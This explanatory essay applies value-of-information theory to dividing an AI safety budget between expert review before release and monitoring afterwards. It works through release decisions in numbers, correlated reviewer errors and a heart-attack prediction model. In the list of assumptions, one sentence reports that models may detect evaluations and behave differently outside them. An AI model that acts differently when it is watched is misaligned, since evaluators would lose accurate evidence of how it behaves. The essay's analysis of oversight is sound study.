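# Value-of-information analysis for choosing between AI monitoring and expert review, and where its assumptions fail

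## How Howard's method prices an observation, and what it assumes

Value-of-information analysis is a method from decision theory for estimating the value of learning something before acting. That value is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it, before subtracting the observation's cost. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the method in "Information Value Theory" (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

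The method seems to fit a choice faced by people who release AI systems. A developer, company or regulator has a fixed amount of money and time for finding out whether a system is safe, and whatever it spends on expert review is unavailable for monitoring. In expert review, people with relevant skill examine the system and judge its safety before deployment. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour in use so that the operator can correct, limit or withdraw the system.

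The two also look at different things. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that evaluations before release are now common but take place mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A model can also give different outputs for the same input, so one clean test result is weaker evidence than it would be for a bridge or a valve. Monitoring covers real use, but only once the system could hurt someone.

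Howard began by criticizing information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. Shannon's measure of information depends only on how probable a message is. If a person is as likely to be ruined on the stock market as to eat whale steak tonight, news of either event carries the same amount of information. Howard argued that a decision-maker could not use such a measure to judge which uncertainty matters, because it leaves out the consequences.

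### The formulas

Howard's method takes four inputs. The decision is a set of possible actions, such as releasing a model or holding it back. The states are the different ways the world might be, such as "this model has a dangerous flaw", and the decision-maker does not know which one is true. The prior is the probability P(s) that she gives to each state s before observing anything. The outcome model lists what happens under every action a in every state s and assigns a gain or loss U(a, s) to each outcome.

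With only the prior to go on, the best she can expect is

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

That is, for each action she multiplies the gain in every state by the probability of that state, adds up, and picks the action with the highest total. Now suppose that someone who always knows the true state, a "clairvoyant" in Howard's term, offers to reveal it before she chooses. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what this would add:

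EVPI = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − V₀

Real observations give a signal x, such as a panel's verdict of "unsafe" or a jump in complaints. How much a signal means depends on how often it turns up in each state. For a safety check, those figures are the detection rate (how often the check flags a flawed system) and the false-alarm rate (how often it flags a sound one). Bayes' rule combines them with the prior to give P(s | x), the probability of each state after the signal. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is then

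EVSI = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) U(a, s) − V₀

A little rearranging gives the rule on which most of the practical use depends. Let a* be the action that is best on the prior alone. The prior is the average of the probabilities she will hold after the various signals, so V₀ is also the average, over signals, of what a* would earn after each one. Subtracting signal by signal, and writing E(U(a) | x) for the expected gain from action a after signal x, gives

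EVSI = Σₓ P(x) [maxₐ E(U(a) | x) − E(U(a*) | x)]

The bracket is what she gains by switching away from a* after observing x. It is zero if a* is still the best action. If a* is still best after every possible signal, the observation has no value, even if she learns a lot from it.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* uses the example of a bet on a horse called Red Rum, which wins or loses the bettor $1, with a free tip beforehand. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half the time, and the horse wins 70% of the time after a good forecast and 30% after a bad one. The horse's overall chance of winning is then 50%, so betting without the tip gains nothing on average. A bettor who listens to the tip will bet only after a good forecast, so the tip is worth 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 20 cents. A clairvoyant, whose forecasts are always right, would be worth 50 cents.

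If the two figures are instead 90% and 60%, the prior chance is 75% and betting blind is worth 50 cents. A bad forecast lowers the chance to 60%, which is still a good bet. The bettor therefore bets either way, and the tip is worth nothing even though it changes the probability. A clairvoyant would still be worth 25 cents. An expert panel is likewise worth nothing if even its worst possible report would not delay a launch.

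### Howard's bidding problem

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know what the work will cost, and it treats every cost between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It also does not know its rivals' lowest bid, which it treats as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If its bid b is below that lowest bid, it wins and earns b minus the cost; otherwise it earns nothing.

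A bid of b wins with probability (2 − b)/2, and the average cost is 1/2, so the expected profit is (b − 1/2)(2 − b)/2. The best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 9/32, or 27/96. Howard then calculated the best bid and expected profit if a clairvoyant revealed one or both of the unknowns.

| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither figure | 1.25 | 27/96 | – |
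| Its own cost, p | 1 + p/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just below it, if it exceeds 1/2; otherwise no bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just below the rival bid, if that exceeds the cost; otherwise no bid | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explained that the company can do more with the rival bid because it can then decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing the cost only helps it avoid an unprofitable contract.

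Howard concluded that no real study of the cost can be worth more than 1/96, because a clairvoyant would remove the uncertainty entirely. The company should therefore not hire accountants or production specialists to estimate the cost unless their fee is well below that. He compared clairvoyance to the Carnot engine, an ideal engine whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. EVPI likewise limits how much of a safety budget is worth spending on a review, so a review that costs more can be ruled out before anyone has estimated how good the reviewers are.

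The values of separate observations also don't simply add. Knowing the cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96. A company that knows only the rival bid will sometimes undercut it and win a job that costs more than it pays. Knowing the cost as well prevents that, so this knowledge is worth twice as much to a company that already knows the rival bid. The sum can also be too high, because two reviewers who catch exactly the same flaws are worth no more than one. Valuing expert review and monitoring separately and adding the results can therefore give a total that is too low or too high.

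All these values are averages. In a 1967 sequel, Howard worked out how the gains vary across individual cases. Learning the true cost makes no difference with probability 19/32, and with probability 7/32 it leaves the company worse off than its uninformed bid would have. Learning the rival bid brings a 1/16 chance of an outright loss, whereas a company that bids 1.25 without this information cannot lose money. Accurate information, used correctly, sometimes leads to a worse result, so one bad outcome is weak evidence that a review wasted money.

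### Good's theorem

On average, though, free information cannot make a decision worse. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is just as correct relative to the evidence it takes into account.

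The proof is short. For each action a and signal x, let

f(a, x) = Σₛ P(s) P(x | s) U(a, s)

f(a, x) is the part of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the signal is x. Someone who chooses without seeing the signal has to take the same action whatever it is, so the most she can expect is maxₐ Σₓ f(a, x). If she sees the signal first, she can choose the best action for each one and expect Σₓ maxₐ f(a, x). This second amount is at least as large, because after any signal she can still take the action she would have chosen without looking. The two are equal only if one action is best, or ties for best, whatever the signal. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. If each American state gets the tax regime that most raises its own residents' income, the national total cannot be lower than under any one regime for the whole country.

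L. J. Savage, whose axioms the proof uses, made the point before Good. In 1954 he wrote that "the person is free to ignore the observation", a remark Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Good acknowledged Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer as predecessors, since they had treated the value of sample information in a 1961 textbook. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a closely related argument in 1931.

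The earliest version of the theorem may be Frank Ramsey's, from the 1920s, which stayed among his papers for about sixty years. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, plotted the best result an agent can expect against the probability p that she gives to some proposition. The curve sags in the middle because an agent who is nearly certain knows what to do, while an agent in doubt has to compromise. An observation will raise or lower her probability, but the average of the two possible new values is still p. Her average result after observing therefore lies on the straight line between two points of the curve, and that line is above the curve at p. The gap between them is the gain from observing, which is positive unless the observation is irrelevant.

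### The premises that critics reject

Critics mostly accept the inequality and dispute the proof's assumptions. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists several of these, including that the experiment does not affect the state. An Abbott and Costello film shows how this can fail. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it beforehand to check that it is dry. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a more everyday example, in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography should turn down a free plot summary because knowing the villain spoils the novel.

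Schwarz also describes a predictor who put $1 in a black box if she expected the chooser to look out of the window before choosing, or $2 in a white box if she expected him not to. A chooser who thinks both equally likely, and does not look, takes the white box and can expect $1. Looking would convince him that the predictor foresaw it, so he would switch to the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by his original probabilities. He would switch because he looked, regardless of what he saw, and Good's formula has no term for the effect of looking itself.

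The proof also requires the decision-maker to be certain that she will handle the evidence well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst option. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, makes the same point about ordinary people. He prefers to grade papers without seeing names because he might read too much into a student's previous A. That seems right, and the same applies to any executive who knows that a vivid anecdote will sway her more than it should.

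Another premise is that the possible signals do not overlap. Ahmed and Salow picture an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in sixty directions. An observer can place the hand only to within one step. If it points at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she favours "even" and is wrong. The same happens at every position. If she can buy a bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays a dollar, she would buy neither without looking, but after looking she buys the losing one every time. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether a glance really works like this. They claim only that the supposed platitude that free information is always worth gathering should not depend on the answer.

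Other people can also make information harmful. Wheeler takes an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne, in which two players do not know which of two states they are in and each gets a payoff of 2. If one player learns the state and the other knows she has learned it, he changes his move to protect himself, and her payoff falls to at most 1.5. She cannot avoid this loss by ignoring what she knows, because he will not believe that she is ignoring it.

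The unmarked clock example has little bearing on a safety budget. The match and game examples are much more relevant, because a test can damage the thing being tested, and anyone who knows that a company is looking may behave differently.

### The two values of monitoring

Monitoring can be worth its cost in two ways, and the formulas above cover only the first, which is that it informs later choices. After some weeks of logs and complaints, the operator decides whether to leave the system running, restrict it or withdraw it. Rao and colleagues add that signals from real use also help developers build safeguards, design the next system and improve pre-release tests. EVSI can account for all these benefits with one adjustment for delay. Suppose a fault would cost $10 million a month for a year, and the monitoring team needs three months to confirm it. Withdrawing the system then saves $90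 million, whereas experts who found the fault before deployment would have saved the full $120 million.

Monitoring can also stop harm directly. A filter that blocks a fraudulent payment prevents a loss whether or not anyone reconsiders the release. An operator might already know that one output in 10,000 is harmful, that each harmful output costs $500, and that the product is worth running anyway. No state is uncertain, so EVPI is zero and reviewing the release decision is worth nothing. At a million outputs a month, a filter that catches 80% of the harmful ones still saves $40,000 a month, less the cost of the good outputs it blocks by mistake. In the formulas, this saving changes the outcome model U(a, s) and leaves P(s) as it was. Monitoring can therefore be worth more than EVPI, which is the most that any observation can be worth.

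An analyst can restore the ceiling by treating each output as a separate decision to block or let through, with its own EVPI. The totals stay the same. In practice, the more likely mistake is to count the same harm twice, because a filter prevents no further harm once the logs have led to a withdrawal. The kind of monitoring also matters, because a dashboard that staff read once a week can support a decision to withdraw the system but can't block outputs. Expert review doesn't prevent harm directly either, since someone must still fix the flaws it finds or hold the release.

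### The six assumptions

Anyone who divides a safety budget with these formulas is assuming six things.

1. Everyone with a say in the decision agrees on one prior. Each formula contains a single P(s), so advisers who put the chance of a dangerous flaw at 1% and at 30% will get different prices for the same review. A decision-maker can work with the whole range instead, but she then needs a rule for deciding with several priors, and Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, discuss how such beliefs come into conflict with the principle that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence.

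2. The decision-maker knows the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and neither shifts because someone is checking the system. The economists Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, point out that the standard analysis supposes precise knowledge of how signals arise. Without it, the probabilities after a signal are only partly known too. Rao and colleagues cite models that could detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they act differently outside one.

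3. The outcome model is complete and every loss in it is finite. A harm that nobody listed counts as zero. An infinite loss swamps everything else: as long as the flaw keeps any probability at all, releasing is never the best action, and no imperfect review can be worth anything.

4. Observing changes nothing except what the decision-maker knows and how much of the budget is left. A safety test that does damage of its own breaks this assumption, as Costello did with his match.

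5. Whoever decides sees the result, acts on it and bears the consequences. In the formulas one person does all three. In a company, the reviewer who finds the flaw, the executive who signs off the release and the stranger who gets hurt are usually different people.

6. The evidence applies to the system as people will use it. Reviewers examine one version of a model, often without the tools, filters and other software that will surround it in a product, and the developer may change any of these after the review ends.

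## A release decision worked in numbers: an expert panel, monitoring, or both

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a model it has built or hold it back. It estimates a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous flaw. Releasing a sound model would gain $100 million, releasing a flawed one would lose $600 million, and holding the model back would gain nothing. These figures are made up. Later amounts are in millions of dollars and exclude the cost of the checks unless stated otherwise.

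Without any checks, releasing has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30, so the company releases. With perfect information, the company would stop the release whenever the model was flawed, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 100 = 90. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 60.

### The expert panel

The company could ask a panel of experts to review the model before release. The panel has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

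Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be flawed and 900 sound. The panel would flag 70 of the flawed ones and 180 of the sound ones. The company should hold all 250 flagged models even though most are sound, because releasing them would gain 180 × 100 = 18,000 and lose 70 × 600 = 42,000. Holding them avoids a net loss of 24,000, so the panel's EVSI is 24 per model across all 1,000. The company should release the 750 models that the panel clears, since only 30 of them are flawed.

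The panel is worth 36 less than the clairvoyant. Half of that shortfall comes from the 30 flawed models the panel clears, and half from the 180 sound models it delays. If the panel's true detection rate were lower than the company believes, each percentage point of difference would reduce the panel's value by another 0.6.

### Monitoring, and the cost of finding out late

Alternatively, the company could release the model and monitor it. Monitoring detects 90% of flaws, and the company then withdraws the model. Some harm has happened by then, so the company loses L instead of 600. Monitoring also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. The company restricts these until it resolves the mistake, which cuts their gain from 100 to 60.

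Out of 1,000 models, monitoring catches 90 flawed ones and saves 600 − L on each. It also costs 40 on each of 45 sound ones. Per model, its value is

0.09 × (600 − L) − 1.8 = 52.2 − 0.09L

Whether monitoring is worth more than the panel now depends on L. If the loss of 600 would build up evenly over a year, L = 150 means the company withdraws the model after three months, and L = 400 means it does so after eight. Monitoring is worth 38.7 in the first case and 16.2 in the second. It exceeds the panel's 24 as long as L is below about 313, or a little over six months of harm. Above that, the panel is worth more, even though it misses three times as many flaws and raises four times as many false alarms.

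Harm doesn't always build up evenly. If a flaw lets someone steal a database on the first day, L is close to 600 however quickly the staff react. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse a regulator with the same difficulty. The regulator learns more about an activity's effects on others only after someone has undertaken it, when undoing it is costly.

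Other models leave this harm out. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, compare a firm that investigates harm before launch with a regulator that investigates afterwards, using AI as one of their motivating cases. For simplicity, they assume that the product causes no harm while the regulator investigates, which amounts to setting L at zero and favours checking after release. They do include a disadvantage of checking early, because the firm diverts resources from development and so becomes less likely to have a product at all. They conclude that the main responsibility should go to whichever party can investigate more cheaply. If L is large, that comparison would also need to include the harm done while the regulator investigates.

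### Buying both

Monitoring makes it less dangerous to release a model the panel has flagged. Releasing a sound model under monitoring gains 98 on average, because 5% of the time it gains only 60. Releasing a flawed one loses 0.9L + 60 on average, assuming monitoring catches flaws the panel flagged and flaws it missed equally often.

When L = 150, releasing the panel's 250 flagged models under monitoring gains 180 × 98 = 17,640 and loses 70 × 195 = 13,650. The gain is larger, so the company should release the flagged models too. The panel adds no value in this case because its verdict doesn't change the decision. This is true for any L below about 213, or a little over four months of harm. At L = 150, a company that had both checks and treated every flag as a veto would be 3.99 worse off per model than one with monitoring alone.

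At L = 400, each flawed model under monitoring loses 420 on average. Releasing the flagged models would lose 29,400 and gain only 17,640, so the company should hold them. The panel therefore adds 11.76 to the value of monitoring. Together the two are worth 27.96, less than the 40.2 we would get by adding their separate values.

| L | Panel alone | Monitoring alone | Both | Panel adds to monitoring | Monitoring adds to panel |
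|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 0 | 14.7 |
| 250 | 24 | 29.7 | 32.01 | 2.31 | 8.01 |
| 400 | 24 | 16.2 | 27.96 | 11.76 | 3.96 |

Monitoring adds only 3.96 per model to the panel's value at L = 400 because the panel has already stopped 70 of the 100 flawed models. Monitoring catches 27 of the other 30 and saves 200 on each, which averages 5.4 across all the models reviewed. Its false alarms on the 720 sound models that the panel cleared cost 1.44 on the same average.

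### How strong a flag has to be

The panel is worth money because its flag is strong enough evidence to stop a release. Holding a model saves 600 if it is flawed and gives up 100 if it is sound, so holding is the better choice when the odds of a flaw are above 1 to 6. The company starts with odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio must exceed 9/6 = 1.5 to justify holding, and the panel's ratio is 0.70/0.20 = 3.5.

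If the reviewers were weaker, flagging 50% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones, a flawed model would be only 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as a sound one. The company would release the model even after a flag from one reviewer, so a single review would be worth nothing.

Two reviewers who work independently can do better than one. If both flag the model, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56, which is just high enough to justify holding it. They both flag 25 of the 100 flawed models and 144 of the 900 sound ones. Holding those models avoids a loss of 15,000 and gives up 14,400, a net gain of 600, so the two reviews together are worth 0.6 per model.

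| Independent reviewers | Flags needed to hold | Total value | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never enough | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.62 | 0.88 |

The third reviewer adds more than the second, and the fourth adds less than the third. The gains remain uneven after that, as a fifth reviewer would add 0.79 and a sixth would add 1.08.

Monitoring raises the threshold because it reduces the loss from a mistaken release. At L = 400, a flag must be 2.1 times likelier from a flawed model than from a sound one. At L = 150, it must be 4.5 times likelier, which is above the panel's 3.5. When three weak reviewers all flag a model, their combined ratio is only 1.95. A company that already has monitoring with L = 400 would therefore gain nothing from the first three reviewers, and hiring all four would be worth 0.37 instead of 2.62.

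### Substitutes and complements

Two checks are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, illustrate this with a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes for her. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because neither predicts rain well by itself, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

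The panel and monitoring are substitutes in the release decision, and the first two weak reviewers are complements. A buyer needs to know the value of both checks together minus the value of the one she already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that this marginal value can be any multiple of what the second check is worth alone, from zero upwards. In their example, a doctor treats a very rare disease only if its probability is above a certain threshold. The doctor's examination and an AI system's reading may together raise the probability that far even if neither can alone. The same may be true of dangerous flaws in a model if they are rare and holding the model back is expensive.

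*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, under which two signals are complements or substitutes only if the relationship holds in every possible decision. Chen and Waggoner define it for one decision at a time, which suits a safety budget better because the same panel can be worth 11.76 or nothing to a company with monitoring, depending on L.

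Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, found a test for when overlap can occur. One check can lower the value of another only if the first could change the decision by itself. A reviewer too weak to do that never makes a second reviewer less useful, because the weak reviewer is worth nothing alone and the pair cannot be worth less than the second reviewer alone.

The converse does not hold, because two checks that can each change the decision may still be complements. Shah and colleagues give an example with three states, two specialised actions and a safe one. When both sources bear on the choice between the specialised actions, seeing the first cuts the value of the second from 2.5 to about 0.09. With a different starting belief, each source can move the decision from the safe action to a different specialised action. Seeing the first source then makes the second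 2.25 times as valuable. Their theorem concerns two observations before a single decision, so it does not strictly cover monitoring, which starts after the release. The overlap arises in a similar way, though, because the panel can stop a release by itself and leaves monitoring fewer flaws to find.

Figueroa and colleagues use "substitutes" and "complements" differently, to describe how the efficient amounts of investigation by the firm and the regulator change as a product becomes more valuable. If the product's value is below its expected harm, the regulator should investigate more and the firm less as the value rises, and they call the two substitutes. If its value is above its expected harm, both should investigate less as the value rises, and they call the two complements. The model in the release decision is worth more than its expected harm, so it falls under their complements case,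 even though the panel's findings and monitoring's findings are substitutes in the sense used above. It would therefore be a mistake to cite "complements" from their paper as a reason to pay for both checks.

### Shared blind spots

The calculations so far assume that monitoring is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the panel missed it. This is optimistic if both look for the same things. Suppose monitoring catches every flaw that the panel flags but only two thirds of those it misses. Its overall detection rate is still 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 90%, and its value alone is unchanged, but at L = 400 it adds only 2.56 to the panel instead of 3.96. If it instead caught every flaw that the panel misses and six sevenths of the rest, its overall detection rate would again be 90%, but it would add 4.56. A buyer therefore needs the supplier to give the detection rate for flaws that the panel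 misses, as well as the overall rate.

Correlated errors reduce the value of the weak reviewers even more. The pair is worth 0.6 if they err independently. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, both among flawed models and among sound ones, the value of holding a model when both flag it falls to 0.6 − 6.6ρ, which reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.09.

Measured correlations among AI reviewers are far higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics in which n is the number of judges:

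effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine model judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. On every dataset, the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

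The task was judging sentences, so the figures don't carry over directly to dangerous flaws. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found the same problem. It used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges and got about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for an existing model.

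Human reviewers can share blind spots too because, for instance, they trained in the same place or read the same test report. Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that, in a general model of estimation errors, a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore look for someone who works differently, even if that person is somewhat less accurate.

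Overlooking the correlation can be worse than having no second reviewer. Someone who overlooks it counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Suppose the two weak reviewers always agree because both rely on the same test. A company that believes they are independent will hold the model whenever both flag it, which happens for 50 of the 100 flawed models and 360 of the 900 sound ones. Holding these models avoids a loss of 30,000 but gives up 36,000, so the second opinion leaves the company worse off by an average of 6 for each of the 1,000 models, before the reviewer's fee.

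### Why the first dollars may buy nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. If a larger amount is worth something, returns must increase over some range. The first dollar spent on information therefore often does less good than some later dollars, whereas people usually expect diminishing returns from spending.

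If a single reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 40%, a flag carries no information when the detection rate is also 40%. Raising the detection rate doesn't change the release decision until it reaches 60%, because only then is a flag 1.5 times as likely for a flawed model as for a sound one. The first 20 percentage points of improvement are worth nothing, and each point after that is worth 0.6.

The theorem also covers decisions with a continuous range of actions, such as how many users to admit in the first week. In Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, the argument runs roughly as follows. A little information shifts the best action a little. Since the original action a* was already the best one on the prior, a small move away from it makes almost no difference to the expected gain. That leaves the direct effect of the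 change in the signals' probabilities. Write q′(x | s) for the rate at which the probability of signal x in state s changes as information first increases from zero. The marginal value is then

Σₛ P(s) U(a*, s) Σₓ q′(x | s) = 0

It is zero because the probabilities of all the signals in a state always add up to one, so their changes must cancel out.

Radner and Stiglitz assumed that the numbers of states and signals are finite. They also assumed that the signals' probabilities change smoothly as information increases from zero, and that the best action approaches a* as information shrinks to zero, whatever the signal is. They concluded from the result that buyers will not purchase small amounts of information, that demand will jump when the price crosses some level, and that people will tend to specialise in producing information.

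Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and signals and examined what happens when its conditions fail. One exception is a decision-maker who is already indifferent between two actions. If the prior had been one in seven, releasing and holding would have been equally good, and even a weak signal would have had value. Another exception is a rare but conclusive signal. If a reviewer searches for a working exploit and never reports one that isn't real, each percentage point of detection is worth 0.6, starting with the first, because a single reproducible exploit is enough to settle the decision.

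Chade and Schlee also asked whether the result depends on how information is measured. Relabelling the units cannot remove the problem when the first unit costs something. Several economists had found diminishing returns when they measured information by the number of independent observations, but Chade and Schlee constructed a case in which returns increase without limit even by that measure. They concluded that the theorem's conditions are strong, but that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

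Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replied that the answer depends on who picks the information. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, and many different signals can contain the same amount. Returns never increase and the first unit has positive value if she always gets the signal most useful for her decision, but the first units are almost always worthless if she always gets the least useful one.

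These results are compatible. A buyer with a small budget should spend it on a narrow search for proof rather than a weak general opinion. The search usually finds nothing, but it changes the decision when it succeeds, whereas the opinion shifts beliefs slightly in every case without changing any decision.

### How to spend the budget

A company should list the combinations of checks it could afford, work out what each combination is worth as a whole, and subtract its cost. After choosing the best combination, it can adjust the size of each check until the last unit adds about as much as it costs. Comparing marginal value with marginal cost from the start can go wrong, because the first unit may add nothing even when the fourth is worth much more than it costs.

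Suppose the panel and monitoring cost 5 each and L = 400. After costs, the panel alone is worth 19, monitoring alone 11.2, and both together 17.96, so the company should buy only the panel. If it had added the separate values, it would have valued the pair at 30.2 and bought both. At L = 150, it should buy only monitoring, which is worth 33.7 after costs.

When reviewers are complements, a manager may stop hiring too soon. If each weak reviewer charges 0.5 and only four are available, hiring one loses 0.5, hiring two loses 0.4, hiring three gains 0.24 and hiring four gains 0.62. A manager who tries one reviewer and sees no benefit might reasonably cancel the programme, but would miss the gain from hiring three or four.

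Comparing every combination is laborious when there are many checks, since ten checks can form 1,023 packages. Chen and Waggoner showed that when the checks are substitutes, efficient algorithms can find a package with at least 63% of the best possible value. No such guarantee exists for complements. A developer with five or six candidate checks can calculate the value of every package.

The company also doesn't have to decide in advance how much review to buy. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model evidence that arrives continuously. The planner keeps testing until the probability that the product is good rises far enough to approve it or falls far enough to abandon it. After approval she keeps learning, and she withdraws the product if the probability drops below a third level. The company could likewise hire the weak reviewers one at a time. Once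 two of the four have cleared the model, three flags are no longer possible, so the company can release the model and save any remaining fees.

Some budgets are too small for expert review or monitoring to help. With 1 to spend, the company could hire two weak reviewers, who are worth only 0.6. By comparison, a narrow test that catches just 2% of flaws but never raises a false alarm would be worth 1.2. If the full loss builds up evenly over a year, a monitoring team so small that it needs more than about eleven and a half months to confirm a fault loses at least as much through false alarms as it saves through withdrawals.

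## Two cases where the calculation can be done: a heart attack model and a refund agent

The detection rates and losses in the release decision were invented. For some automated systems, people can measure these figures or set them by policy. One example is a statistical model that predicts which patients will die soon after a heart attack. Someone must decide how much more testing the model needs before doctors rely on it. Another example is an AI agent that pays refunds. The company must decide how many payments its staff should review once the agent is running.

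### The heart attack model

In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022), Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues calculated the value of testing a heart attack model on more patients. The model uses a patient's age, blood pressure, pulse and a few facts about the heart attack to estimate the chance of death within 30 days. They fitted it to the 17,796 patients treated outside the United States in GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs. They then tested it on a random sample of only 500 of the trial's 23,034 American patients, because most validation studies are small. Of those 500, 43 died.

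Doctors would give more aggressive treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 2%. They could also ignore the model and treat everyone, or no one. To compare the three strategies, Sadatsafavi and colleagues used net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006:

net benefit = TP − FP × z/(1 − z)

TP is the share of all patients who get the treatment and would die within 30 days without it. FP is the share who get it needlessly, and z is the treatment threshold. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

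The weight on needless treatments follows from the threshold. A doctor who treats patients above 2% risk and not below it must be indifferent at 2%. Among 100 patients with that risk, 2 will die and 98 will survive, so this doctor values treating the 2 as much as sparing the 98 a needless treatment. One missed case therefore counts as much as 49 needless treatments.

In the sample, using the model had a net benefit 0.0020 higher than treating everyone, equivalent to 2 fewer missed cases per 1,000 patients. A later paper, *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2025), gives the counts. Of the 457 survivors, the model put 147 below the threshold, and sparing them treatment is worth 147/49 = 3 missed cases. Of the 43 patients who died, it missed 2 by putting them below the threshold too. The net gain is equivalent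 to one fewer missed case in 500 patients, and one more missed case would have reduced it to zero.

### Pricing the uncertainty with a bootstrap

In Howard's terms, the states here are the possible true net benefits of the strategies among American patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues got the probabilities of these states from the sample with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole population and draws new samples from it.

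1. Calculate the model's predicted risk for each of the 500 patients.
2. Draw 500 patients at random from the sample, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the net benefit of using the model and of treating everyone in this new sample. Record the higher of the two, or zero if both are negative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 10,000 draws).
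5. Average the recorded figures, and subtract the average net benefit of the strategy that does best overall.

The result is the EVPI. A few of the draws look like this:

| Draw | Use the model | Treat everyone | Best strategy's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0830 | 0.0801 | 0.0830 |
| 2 | 0.0936 | 0.1010 | 0.1010 |
| 3 | 0.0787 | 0.0784 | 0.0787 |
| 10,000 | 0.0704 | 0.0654 | 0.0704 |
| Average of all draws | 0.0694 | 0.0674 | 0.0699 |

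If the second draw were true, a clairvoyant would tell the doctors to drop the model and treat everyone, which would gain 0.0074. In the other three draws shown, she would change nothing. Using the model was the best strategy in 75.9% of all draws, and treating everyone was best in the other 24.1%. The EVPI is 0.0699 − 0.0694 = 0.0005.

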